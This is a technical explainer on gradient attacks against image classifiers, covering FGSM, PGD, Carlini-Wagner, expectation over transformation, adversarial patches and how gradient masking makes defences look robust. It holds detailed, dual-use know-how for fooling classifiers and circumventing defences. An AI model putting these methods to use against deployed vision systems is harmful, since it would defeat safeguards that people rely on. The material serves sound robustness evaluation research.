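# Differentiability, backpropagation and sampled expectations in gradient attacks on image classifiers

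## How a gradient attack on an image classifier works

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. To a person, it usually looks unchanged. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported such images for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found these images by searching for pixel changes that increased the network's prediction error. Many later attacks do the same, using a gradient to guide the search. The gradient is the list of rates at which the error changes as each pixel changes. Most people who run these attacks are researchers who want to know how much tampering a classifier can withstand.

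### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers at each point, for red, green and blue, and an attack treats each number as a separate pixel. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, are 32 by 32 points, so each consists of 3,072 numbers.

A classifier is a function that takes this list, x, and returns one number per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a neural network as a chain of layers in which F₁ acts first:

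F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁

Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies some simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. What comes out of Fₙ are the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, one raw score per class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the largest logit. Many systems resize or compress an image before they classify it. The pipeline is every step from the image the attacker controls to the classifier's output, and in the simplest case it is just the classifier.

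A toy classifier makes the arithmetic visible. It has three pixels, a, b and c, and two classes, cat and dog. The cat logit minus the dog logit is the margin:

m = 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.55

A positive margin means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". A picture of a cat with pixels (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) has a margin of 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.55 = 0.35. Softmax turns this into a probability of 0.59 for "cat", so the label is correct, but only narrowly.

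### Budgets, targets and access

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial image. Given an image x that the classifier labels correctly, a second image is adversarial if it is a valid image, the classifier labels it incorrectly, and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

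Three distances are commonly used. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. The toy cat's distance from "dog" is different under each. Moving all three pixels by 0.1 in the right directions brings the margin to exactly zero, so any L∞ budget above 0.1 is enough to flip the label. The L2 distance to the boundary is about 0.153. Changing one pixel is enough under L0, since lowering a by a little more than 0.175 flips the label. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with its distance and budget.

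Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10. They also note that no classifier can withstand a budget above 0.5, because an attacker could then turn any image a uniform grey. None of these distances matches human sight very well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but produces a large L2 distance.

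An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label. The difference matters most when there are many classes. The usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found untargeted success on ImageNet rather uninteresting when it only swapped one breed of sled dog for another, so they aimed instead for the class the network had given the lowest probability. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defender to make, since it rules out every wrong label.

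In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights, and can compute gradients from them. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs. If the classifier behaves randomly, the white-box attacker usually knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draw. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets this condition. An attacker without the weights can still use white-box methods by training a substitute network, attacking it, and trying the results on the original, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

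### The gradient with respect to the pixels

The attacker changes the image to increase a single number, the loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class y. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows as p_y falls. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, consists of the derivatives of L with respect to each pixel.

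Backpropagation computes it in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the layers and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels:

∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … Jₙᵀ ∇_z L

Here Jₖ is the table of derivatives of layer k's outputs with respect to its inputs, and ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns. The computation starts at the right-hand end, with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. These are pᵢ for each wrong class and p_y − 1, which is negative, for the correct one. So the loss rises when the correct logit falls or a wrong logit rises, and among the wrong logits it rises most steeply for the class that already has the highest probability. Multiplying by the last layer's derivatives gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's input. Repeating this for each earlier layer eventually gives one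 derivative per pixel.

In the toy example, the chain rule multiplies two derivatives. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.59 − 1 = −0.41, and the derivatives of the margin with respect to the pixels a, b and c are (2, −1, 0.5). Their product is roughly (−0.83, 0.41, −0.21), so the attacker can raise the loss by lowering a, raising b and lowering c.

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of pixels. Without it, the attacker would have to change each pixel value slightly, one at a time, and measure the effect on the loss. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that this would take 120,001 evaluations for a 200 × 200 colour image.

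Training uses the same machinery for a different end. There the images stay fixed and the weights θ move, downhill, so as to reduce the average loss over a whole data set. In an attack the weights stay fixed and the pixels of one image move uphill. Mądry and colleagues put both into one expression:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training, which trains on images that an attack has perturbed.

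### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function reduces each non-zero entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative moves by exactly ε. This is the right step under an L∞ constraint, because moving a pixel by less than ε would not use the full change allowed. With ε = 0.15, the toy image goes from (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.55, 0.05). The new margin is 0.9 − 0.55 + 0.025 − 0.55 = −0.175, so the label changes to "dog".

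No other perturbation within that budget lowers the margin further. A linear score with weights wᵢ can change by at most ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|, here 0.15 × 3.5 = 0.525, and the sign step reaches this maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues use the same sum to explain why invisible changes can move the score so far. If an image has 150,000 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.01, and the budget is 0.007, the sign step moves the score by 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel one another and typically move it by about 0.03. In their experiments, a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which the sign step at ε = 0.25 raised to 99%.

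Deep networks are not linear, though. The gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the current image, and a full step of ε may overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues added random starting points, and the result, projected gradient descent or PGD, became the standard white-box attack. For an L∞ budget it goes like this:

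1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Run the current image xₜ through the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to get the input gradient.
4. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Project: bring any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget, and any pixel outside the range 0 to 1 back into it.
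6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations, then check the label. Careful attackers restart from several random points and keep the best result.

As a formula, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The word "descent" is a little misleading, since an untargeted attack increases the loss. A targeted attack replaces y with the target class and subtracts the step to decrease the loss. For an L2 budget, the attacker uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of its sign.

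On the toy example, PGD with α = 0.05 takes the margin from 0.35 to 0.175, then to 0, then to −0.175. A fourth step changes nothing because the projection undoes it. PGD ends at the same point as the single sign step because the score is linear. On a real network, the two attacks give different results. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same network and budget, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

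Mądry and colleagues conjectured, roughly, that no gradient attack does much better than PGD. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Croce and Hein are less confident, and trace PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. They tested 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. PGD with momentum, the fixed-step version that most often did best, left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% when it maximized the cross-entropy, and 50.42% when it maximized the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. In the toy example, that difference is −m.

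### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes a budget and asks whether the label can change within it. Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round and look for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a target class t. They minimise

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and f is a penalty that falls to zero once t has the largest logit. In their L2 attack, which uses the squared distance, f is the largest other logit minus the logit of t, cut off at zero. The constant c sets the exchange rate. If it is too small, the search hardly leaves the original image, and if it is too large, the search rushes to change the label and ends up with a needlessly big perturbation. They find a good value by binary search, solving the whole problem again for each candidate. Szegedy and colleagues had already used a penalty of this sort, with the cross-entropy in the place of f.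 When Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f, the cross-entropy came out worst of those that always succeeded, and there was a factor of three in quality between the best choice and the worst.

Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding can undo a very small perturbation that was only just large enough to fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding, which is a sensible rule for anyone who reports very small perturbations.

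### Where "stochastic" comes from

Stochastic gradient descent is called stochastic because each training step uses a new random batch of images. An attack on one image and one fixed classifier uses no batches, so its gradient is exact up to rounding error. The only random part of PGD is the starting point.

An attacker sometimes needs one perturbation to work under many conditions. A printed picture, for example, may be photographed from angles and in light that the attacker cannot choose. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) optimise the average loss over a distribution of transformations, such as changes in angle and lighting. They call this expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step they sample new transformations, backpropagate through them, and use the sample average to estimate the expectation.

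The images themselves can be random too. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a single sticker that works in any scene. They chose the patch p that maximises

E[ log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t such as a rotation, and all three are random. There is no limit on how far the patch's own pixels may move; the attacker is confined to part of the picture instead. In their demonstration a network labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table it answered "toaster" with 99%.

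### Why researchers measure robustness by attacking

Checking whether an image has an adversarial example within a given budget by trying every candidate is infeasible. At a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, each color value of each pixel in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which makes up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Random sampling is also a poor way to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Their adversarial examples, with distortions about a sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

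Researchers estimate robustness by running the attack on every test image that the classifier gets right. They report robust accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly afterwards. Finding an adversarial example proves that an image is vulnerable, but an attack can fail to find one that exists. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to get.

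Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that such an attacker exists. They argue that someone who can alter pixels inside a secured system might as well alter the prediction, and they would rather see work on stickers and other physical tampering. This is a fair objection to using gradient attacks to forecast crime, but a weaker one to using them to find the worst case within a stated perturbation budget, regardless of who or what might cause it.

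Weak attacks are a bigger problem because they make classifiers look more robust than they are. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on 100% of the images they tried. Croce and Hein later retested more than 50 published classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one classifier, and for 13 of them it fell by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become a popular benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for this reason, noting that robustness figures are often wrong. Some of the overstated figures came from badly tuned attacks. Others came from gradient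 masking, where the attack fails because it lacks useful gradients, even though adversarial examples still exist.

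## What the attack needs from the gradient

PGD steps in the direction of the signs of the values that backpropagation returns. To be useful to the attack, the gradient must exist, be nonzero, and point in a direction that raises the loss. Differentiability in the textbook sense covers only the first condition, and it is a poor guide even to that. Attacks work very well on networks that are not differentiable at infinitely many points, and they can fail on functions that are smooth everywhere.

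### Why attackers want backpropagation

The alternative to backpropagation is to nudge each pixel in turn:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is the image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. This forward difference takes one evaluation at the original image and one more for every pixel. *ZOO* (2017), which presents a black-box attack built on such estimates, uses Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, to show how many evaluations are needed. Its input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 pixel values, so a single gradient takes 268,204 evaluations. Changing each pixel both up and down is more accurate and takes 536,406. Twenty steps of PGD with forward differences would take more than five million evaluations for one image.

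The result would still be inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out that every choice of h leaves some error, since a small h magnifies rounding error and a large one worsens the approximation.

The same survey uses the product x₁x₂…xₙ to show how backpropagation saves computation. Each partial derivative is the product of all the other factors, so computing the n derivatives separately takes on the order of n² multiplications. Backpropagation reuses the partial products from the forward pass and needs only on the order of n. In general, the backward pass does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each link between an operation and one of its inputs, so the total grows with the length of the program and not with the number of pixels. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) show in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic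 differentiation* that backpropagation takes at most five times as many operations as the program itself. This bound holds for any program made of basic arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and ReLU, with each counted as one operation.

The backward pass takes extra memory because it needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. It multiplies the derivative tables of all the layers together, so a table of zeros anywhere in the pipeline makes the whole input gradient zero, and a misleading table can point it in the wrong direction.

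### Kinks

ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, slope 1 for positive inputs, and no slope at exactly zero. A network with thousands of ReLU units can therefore lack a derivative wherever one of them receives exactly zero. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) report in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all, by convention, use a slope of 0 there.

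The convention can produce wrong gradients. The function ReLU(−t) − ReLU(t) + t equals zero for every t, so its slope is also zero, yet at t = 0 backpropagation returns 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. These errors occur only on a set of points with zero volume, and backpropagation returns the true gradient everywhere else. In exact arithmetic, an attack that starts from a random point would almost never land on such a point.

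Bertoin and colleagues found, however, that rounding in computer arithmetic makes it fairly common for a unit's input to fall exactly at the kink. They trained two copies of a network on MNIST with the same starting weights and the same batches, one with slope 0 at the kink and one with slope 1. The weights stayed identical until iteration 65, when a unit received an input of exactly zero, and then diverged. With randomly drawn weights, the choice of slope changed the output of backpropagation somewhere in the data set for 40% of draws in 32-bit arithmetic, all draws in 16-bit and none in 64-bit. The experiment shows that inputs do fall exactly at the kink, but it measured gradients with respect to the weights, so it doesn't show that attacks, which use gradients with respect to the image, suffer much from this.

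Attackers don't check for differentiability before they start, and no known method would let them do so efficiently for every ReLU program. Bolte and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a program lacks a derivative at a given input is NP-hard.

The missing derivative at a kink causes less trouble than the change in slope just beyond it. The gradient reflects only the units that are active at the current image, and a step can switch some of them off and others on. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, measured this on a small CIFAR-10 network. One sign step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of a few neighbouring values. They then retried the failed attacks with smooth substitutes for both functions in the backward pass. For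 a larger network trained on photographs of house numbers, this lowered accuracy under the single-step attack from 49.7% to 39.7%. Under PGD, whose short steps mostly handle kinks without the substitutes, accuracy fell only from 4.1% to 3.8%.

### Steps with no slope

The attacker wants to change the predicted label, but the label's derivative doesn't show how to do so. The label is constant over whole regions of images and jumps at the boundaries between them, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Changing the toy cat's first pixel from 0.6 to 0.599 moves the image slightly closer to "dog", but the label stays "cat". Attacks use a loss because it does change with such a small step.

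The substitution is imperfect because a higher loss does not always mean a better attack. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. An image with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) is classified correctly, yet its cross-entropy of 0.92 is higher than the 0.80 of a misclassified image with probabilities (0.45, 0.55, 0). An attack that keeps the image with the highest loss would discard the misclassified one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent when higher values always mean stronger attacks. In several of the evaluations they re-examined, the loss was so poorly chosen that even a perfect optimiser could have failed.

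Rounding is flat almost everywhere, like the label, but it is applied to the input rather than the output. Suppose the toy system rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before it computes the margin. Rounding leaves the cat (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and its margin of 0.35 unchanged. The slope of the rounding step is zero there, so the input gradient is (0, 0, 0) and PGD started at this image never moves. Yet an adversarial example exists within a budget of 0.16. The image (0.44, 0.56, 0.04) rounds to (0.4, 0.6, 0) and has a margin of −0.35. Mucsányi and colleagues note that JPEG compression contains a rounding step of this kind. Attackers have a fairly simple way around it, which is discussed with the other preprocessing defences.

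### Zeros that come from the arithmetic

A gradient that is mathematically non-zero can round to zero in floating-point arithmetic. This can happen when the classifier is correct and very confident, because the derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits are then all close to zero.

Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 1,000 leaves it exactly as vulnerable to adversarial examples, because every margin keeps its sign and so every image keeps its label. But the cat's margin is now 350, and the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻¹⁵². The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero (underflow), and PGD receives a gradient of zeros.

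Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, found what looks like the same problem in a published defence. The defence pushed a network's units into saturation, where their response curves are nearly flat. In Brendel and Bethge's reconstruction, the gradient was exactly zero in every pixel for 97.9% of the images, so the fast gradient sign method left those images unchanged, and accuracy under attack was 96.6%. They then made the curves less steep only while computing the gradient, and tested the resulting images on the unmodified saturated network. Accuracy fell to 1.7%. They had no access to the original code and could not rule out differences between their network and the published one.

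Ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem. Lee and Chandrakasan found that in undefended networks, many of the images that survived an attack had a loss below 10⁻⁸. They retried the failed attacks with the second most likely class as the target. This works immediately on the scaled-up toy classifier, because the cross-entropy for "dog" is 350 and has a slope well away from zero. For one plain CIFAR-10 network, retrying reduced accuracy under PGD from 6.3% to 0.1%, and under the single-step attack from 28.7% to 9.9%.

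Losses that use the logits directly avoid the exponentials, which is probably part of why Carlini and Wagner, and later Croce and Hein, found that they worked better than the cross-entropy. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the cross-entropy but rescale the logits first. They divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, treat that gap as a constant in the backward pass, and multiply by a factor chosen to keep the relative rounding error small. With a factor of one, the toy cat's margin goes from 350 back to 1, the probability of "cat" becomes 0.73, and the gradient returns with the right signs. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rescaled loss produced stronger attacks than the plain cross-entropy and two logit-based losses. They regard floating-point error as a root cause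 of overestimated robustness. That seems right for confident classifiers, but rescaling the logits does not help with a pipeline that rounds its pixels.

### Slopes that lead nowhere

A gradient can also exist, differ from zero, be computed correctly, and still send the attack the wrong way. Add a tiny ripple to the toy margin:

m = 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.55 + 0.01 · sin(1000a)

This function is smooth everywhere. The ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.01, so it can change the classification only of images that were already very near the boundary between cat and dog. But the derivative with respect to a is now 2 + 10 · cos(1000a), which swings between −8 and 12 and has the wrong sign for about 44% of all values of a. At the cat's value, a = 0.6, it is close to −8. A sign step of 0.15 therefore raises a instead of lowering it, and the margin goes up to about 0.43. The step makes the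 classifier more confident that the picture shows a cat, even though the image that fooled it before, (0.45, 0.55, 0.05), still fools it.

Defenders can produce something similar with a discontinuous activation function. Tramèr and colleagues describe k-Winners-Take-All, which replaces ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the values (0.80, 0.79, 0.10) become (0.80, 0, 0). Raising the middle value by 0.02 changes the output to (0, 0.81, 0). A ReLU unit's output changes gradually because the unit switches at zero, but here a large value disappears and another appears. The layer has an ordinary, non-zero derivative away from the switching points. However, small changes to the image alter which values are kept throughout the network and make the prediction jump about, so the gradient at one image indicates very little about the loss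 a short distance away. The defence's designers intended this effect, but Tramèr and colleagues' attack still succeeded.

Sometimes following the gradient does increase the loss, but slowly. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with an increasingly heavy penalty on large weights and compared it with one trained without the penalty. After five PGD iterations, the penalised network had 7.11% accuracy and the other 0.12%. After a hundred, the penalised network's accuracy had also fallen below 0.1%, so the penalty hadn't made it robust, and five iterations were too few to show this.

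### Gradient masking

The toy classifier with rounded pixels and the one with inflated logits are both cases of gradient masking. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) stress in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that masking can stop an attack without shrinking the set of perturbations that would fool the classifier. An attacker may still find those perturbations with a different loss, with queries alone, or with a substitute for the step that masks the gradient.

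Athalye and colleagues gave the name obfuscated gradients to masking that follows necessarily from how someone designed a defence, as opposed to masking that a network picks up in training. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. The cause may be a non-differentiable step such as rounding, or numerical instability. Athalye and colleagues also include differentiable operations whose gradients do not lead to a higher loss overall.
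- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the classifier makes at test time. A gradient computed for one draw may be a bad guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, typically a defence that runs a network many times in a row. The chain rule multiplies one factor per stage. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷.

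The categories sort defences by cause, which an attacker cannot always identify from the gradient alone. A gradient of zeros, for example, could come from a rounding step or a long chain of computation. The cause matters because each one calls for a different fix: a substitute derivative, an average over random draws, or a change of variables that avoids the long computation.

Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, to find out how common the problem was. They excluded defences with proofs and one meant only for black-box attackers, leaving nine that claimed white-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the defenders had set. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. The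 study changed how researchers test defences, but it covered only one year at one conference, so it does not give a rate for defences in general.

By 2020 nearly all new defences were evaluated with some kind of adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues then tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. The defenders had often reused an attack designed for another defence or optimised the wrong loss, so gradient masking only partly explains why their evaluations overstated robustness.

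Gradient masking still occurs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, rates the topic as "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers both deterministic and random systems. In one case it collects, certain training settings for TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, caused masking and inflated the measured robustness. A fully differentiable method can therefore mask gradients by accident. In another case, evaluators of purification with diffusion models used incorrect gradients.

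Papers that present a classifier now normally check for masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its new defence against the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) studies an older family of classifiers, which label an input by its similarity to training examples. It compares PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from small random changes to the input. The comparison revealed masking in one type of model. PGD was the stronger attack on the others, and the paper concludes that they have no masking. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the comparison attack used only 16 or 32 samples per gradient estimate and could have lost to PGD because it was weak.

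## Estimating an expectation over transformations by an average of samples

A perturbation that works on one image often stops working when the image changes slightly before it reaches the classifier. Changing each of the toy cat's pixels by 0.11 lowers the margin from 0.35 to −0.035, so the label becomes "dog". If the camera's exposure then multiplies every pixel by 1.2, the margin rises to about 0.07 and the label goes back to "cat".

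EOT makes such changes part of the optimisation. For a targeted attack, Athalye and colleagues look for one image x′ that solves this problem:

maximise E[ log P(target class | t(x′)) ]

subject to E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

Both expectations are over transformations t drawn from the attacker's chosen distribution T, and d is a distance. The pixels of x′ must stay between 0 and 1. An ordinary attack is the special case in which T contains only the identity transformation. The distance applies to the transformed images because a classifier or an onlooker sees those images. This matters most when the attacker controls the pattern on an object's surface and the classifier receives only photographs of the object.

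The objective averages log-probabilities, so it puts most weight on the views where the attack is failing badly and does not measure the share of views that succeed. A view in which the target class has a probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9 to the sum being averaged, while raising the probability in a view from 0.6 to 0.9 adds only 0.4.

### Moving the gradient inside the expectation

The attacker needs the gradient of an average over what are usually infinitely many transformations. Write L(t(x)) for the loss at the transformed image and p(t) for the probability density of t. Then

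∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = ∇ₓ ∫ L(t(x)) p(t) dt = ∫ ∇ₓ L(t(x)) p(t) dt = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))]

The middle step moves the gradient inside the integral. The result is again an expectation, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing n transformations independently and averaging:

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x)) = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at the classifier's input, and Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of the transformation tᵢ. The second form shows that backpropagation must continue through the transformation. For a rotation, this step carries each pixel's derivative back to the place in the original image that the pixel came from. In practice, nobody writes out Jᵢ. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that it is enough to compute the average loss over the n samples and apply automatic differentiation to it.

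For the toy cat with brightness factors of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the margins are 0.17, 0.35 and 0.53, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the margin are −0.458, −0.413 and −0.371. The brightness factor also scales each pixel's effect on the margin, so by the chain rule we multiply each derivative by its factor to get −0.366, −0.413 and −0.445. Their average is −0.408. Multiplying by (2, −1, 0.5) gives an estimated gradient of about (−0.82, 0.41, −0.20).

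The exchange of gradient and integral is valid under three conditions:

- The distribution of t does not depend on x.
- For almost every t, the loss L(t(x)) has a gradient at x.
- For small changes h, the loss changes by at most K(t) · ‖h‖, where K(t) has a finite average over T.

The last condition allows kinks but rules out jumps. A ReLU network with a cross-entropy loss satisfies it for rotation, rescaling, brightness changes and added noise, because the network's slope is bounded.

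When the conditions hold, each term of the average has the expected value E[∇ₓ L(t(x))], which equals the gradient the attacker wants. The average of n terms has the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased even for n = 1. More samples reduce its variance, which becomes important for classifiers that randomise their own input.

PGD, however, uses the sign of the gradient, and the sign of an unbiased estimate can be wrong most of the time. Suppose the derivative for some pixel is +3 in a quarter of the views and −0.5 in the others. The average is +0.375, so raising the pixel raises the average loss. An attack that uses one view per step would move the pixel the wrong way three times out of four, and a majority vote among the signs from many views would usually move it the wrong way too. The attacker should therefore average the gradients before taking the sign.

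ReLU networks meet the second condition unless some unit receives exactly zero with positive probability. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) calls this requirement surprisingly restrictive. All the units in one layer can be off at once, and a unit in the next layer whose bias is zero then receives exactly zero. This case is mostly harmless for an image attack, because units that are firmly off stay off when the pixels change slightly, so the true and computed derivatives along that path are both zero.

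The first condition can fail when, for example, camera noise grows with brightness. A pixel with value a might be recorded as a draw from a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation 0.1a, so the distribution depends on the pixel under attack. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the standard remedy, the pathwise estimator, which rewrites the random quantity as a fixed function of the parameter and an independent random number. Here that function is a + 0.1az, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its derivative with respect to a is 1 + 0.1z. The estimator needs a differentiable path from z to the result, which samplers that draw candidates and reject some of them do not provide.

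### A threshold that hides the slope

Suppose a system takes a number x, adds normal noise Z with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and outputs 1 if x + Z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. For any draw of Z, the output is constant in x except for a jump at x = −Z. The sampled gradient is therefore 0 with probability 1, and so is the average of ten million sampled gradients.

The expected output is nevertheless a smooth function of x. It is the probability that x + Z is at least zero, which equals Φ(x/0.1), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At x = 0 its slope is

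1 / (0.1 · √(2π)) ≈ 3.99

The missing slope appears when x changes by a small but finite amount. Suppose x rises from 0 to 0.01 with 1,000 draws of Z held fixed. About 40 of the draws lie between −0.01 and 0, and their outputs change from 0 to 1. The average output therefore rises by about 0.04, which gives a slope of about 0.04/0.01 = 4. Differentiation instead shrinks the change in x to zero with the draws still fixed, so eventually no draw crosses the threshold. The third condition fails because a draw at a distance |Z| below the threshold requires K to be at least 1/|Z|, and the average of 1/|Z| is infinite.

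If ReLU replaces the threshold, the derivative and the expectation can be swapped. At x = 0, half the draws give a slope of 1 and half give 0, and the average, 0.5, is the true slope of the expectation. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* uses these two functions to show that the swap can work when a function lacks a derivative at isolated points, but fails when the function jumps.

Taking more samples does not fix the threshold case, because the error is bias rather than noise. Estimators that use the system's outputs instead of its gradients recover the slope, and attackers rely on them against classifiers that give no gradient.

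An intermediate case is a steep but continuous step, in which a straight ramp from 0 to 1 of width 0.001 replaces the jump. Exchanging the derivative and the expectation is then valid and the estimate is unbiased, but only about one draw in 250 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000. A batch of 40 draws misses the ramp about 85% of the time and returns zero. Otherwise it returns at least 25, more than six times the true value. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024), a paper on training simulated robots, analyses a ramp of this kind and calls the effect "empirical bias". An attacker who sees zeros from a small batch can't tell whether the pipeline contains a jump or just a steep slope.

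EOT attackers face a problem close to the threshold example. They usually report a success rate, the share of transformations under which the classifier outputs the target label. Random angles and lighting may make this rate vary smoothly, but the label has no useful gradient under any single transformation, so EOT optimises the log-probability instead. Averaging over random transformations also does not help if every transformation ends by rounding the pixels, because every sampled gradient is then zero.

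### Fresh samples and fixed sets

The estimator is unbiased at every step if the attack draws new transformations each time. An attacker can instead draw n transformations once and reuse them. The average loss over this fixed set has an exact gradient, which makes the optimisation smoother, but the attack then maximises that average rather than the expectation.

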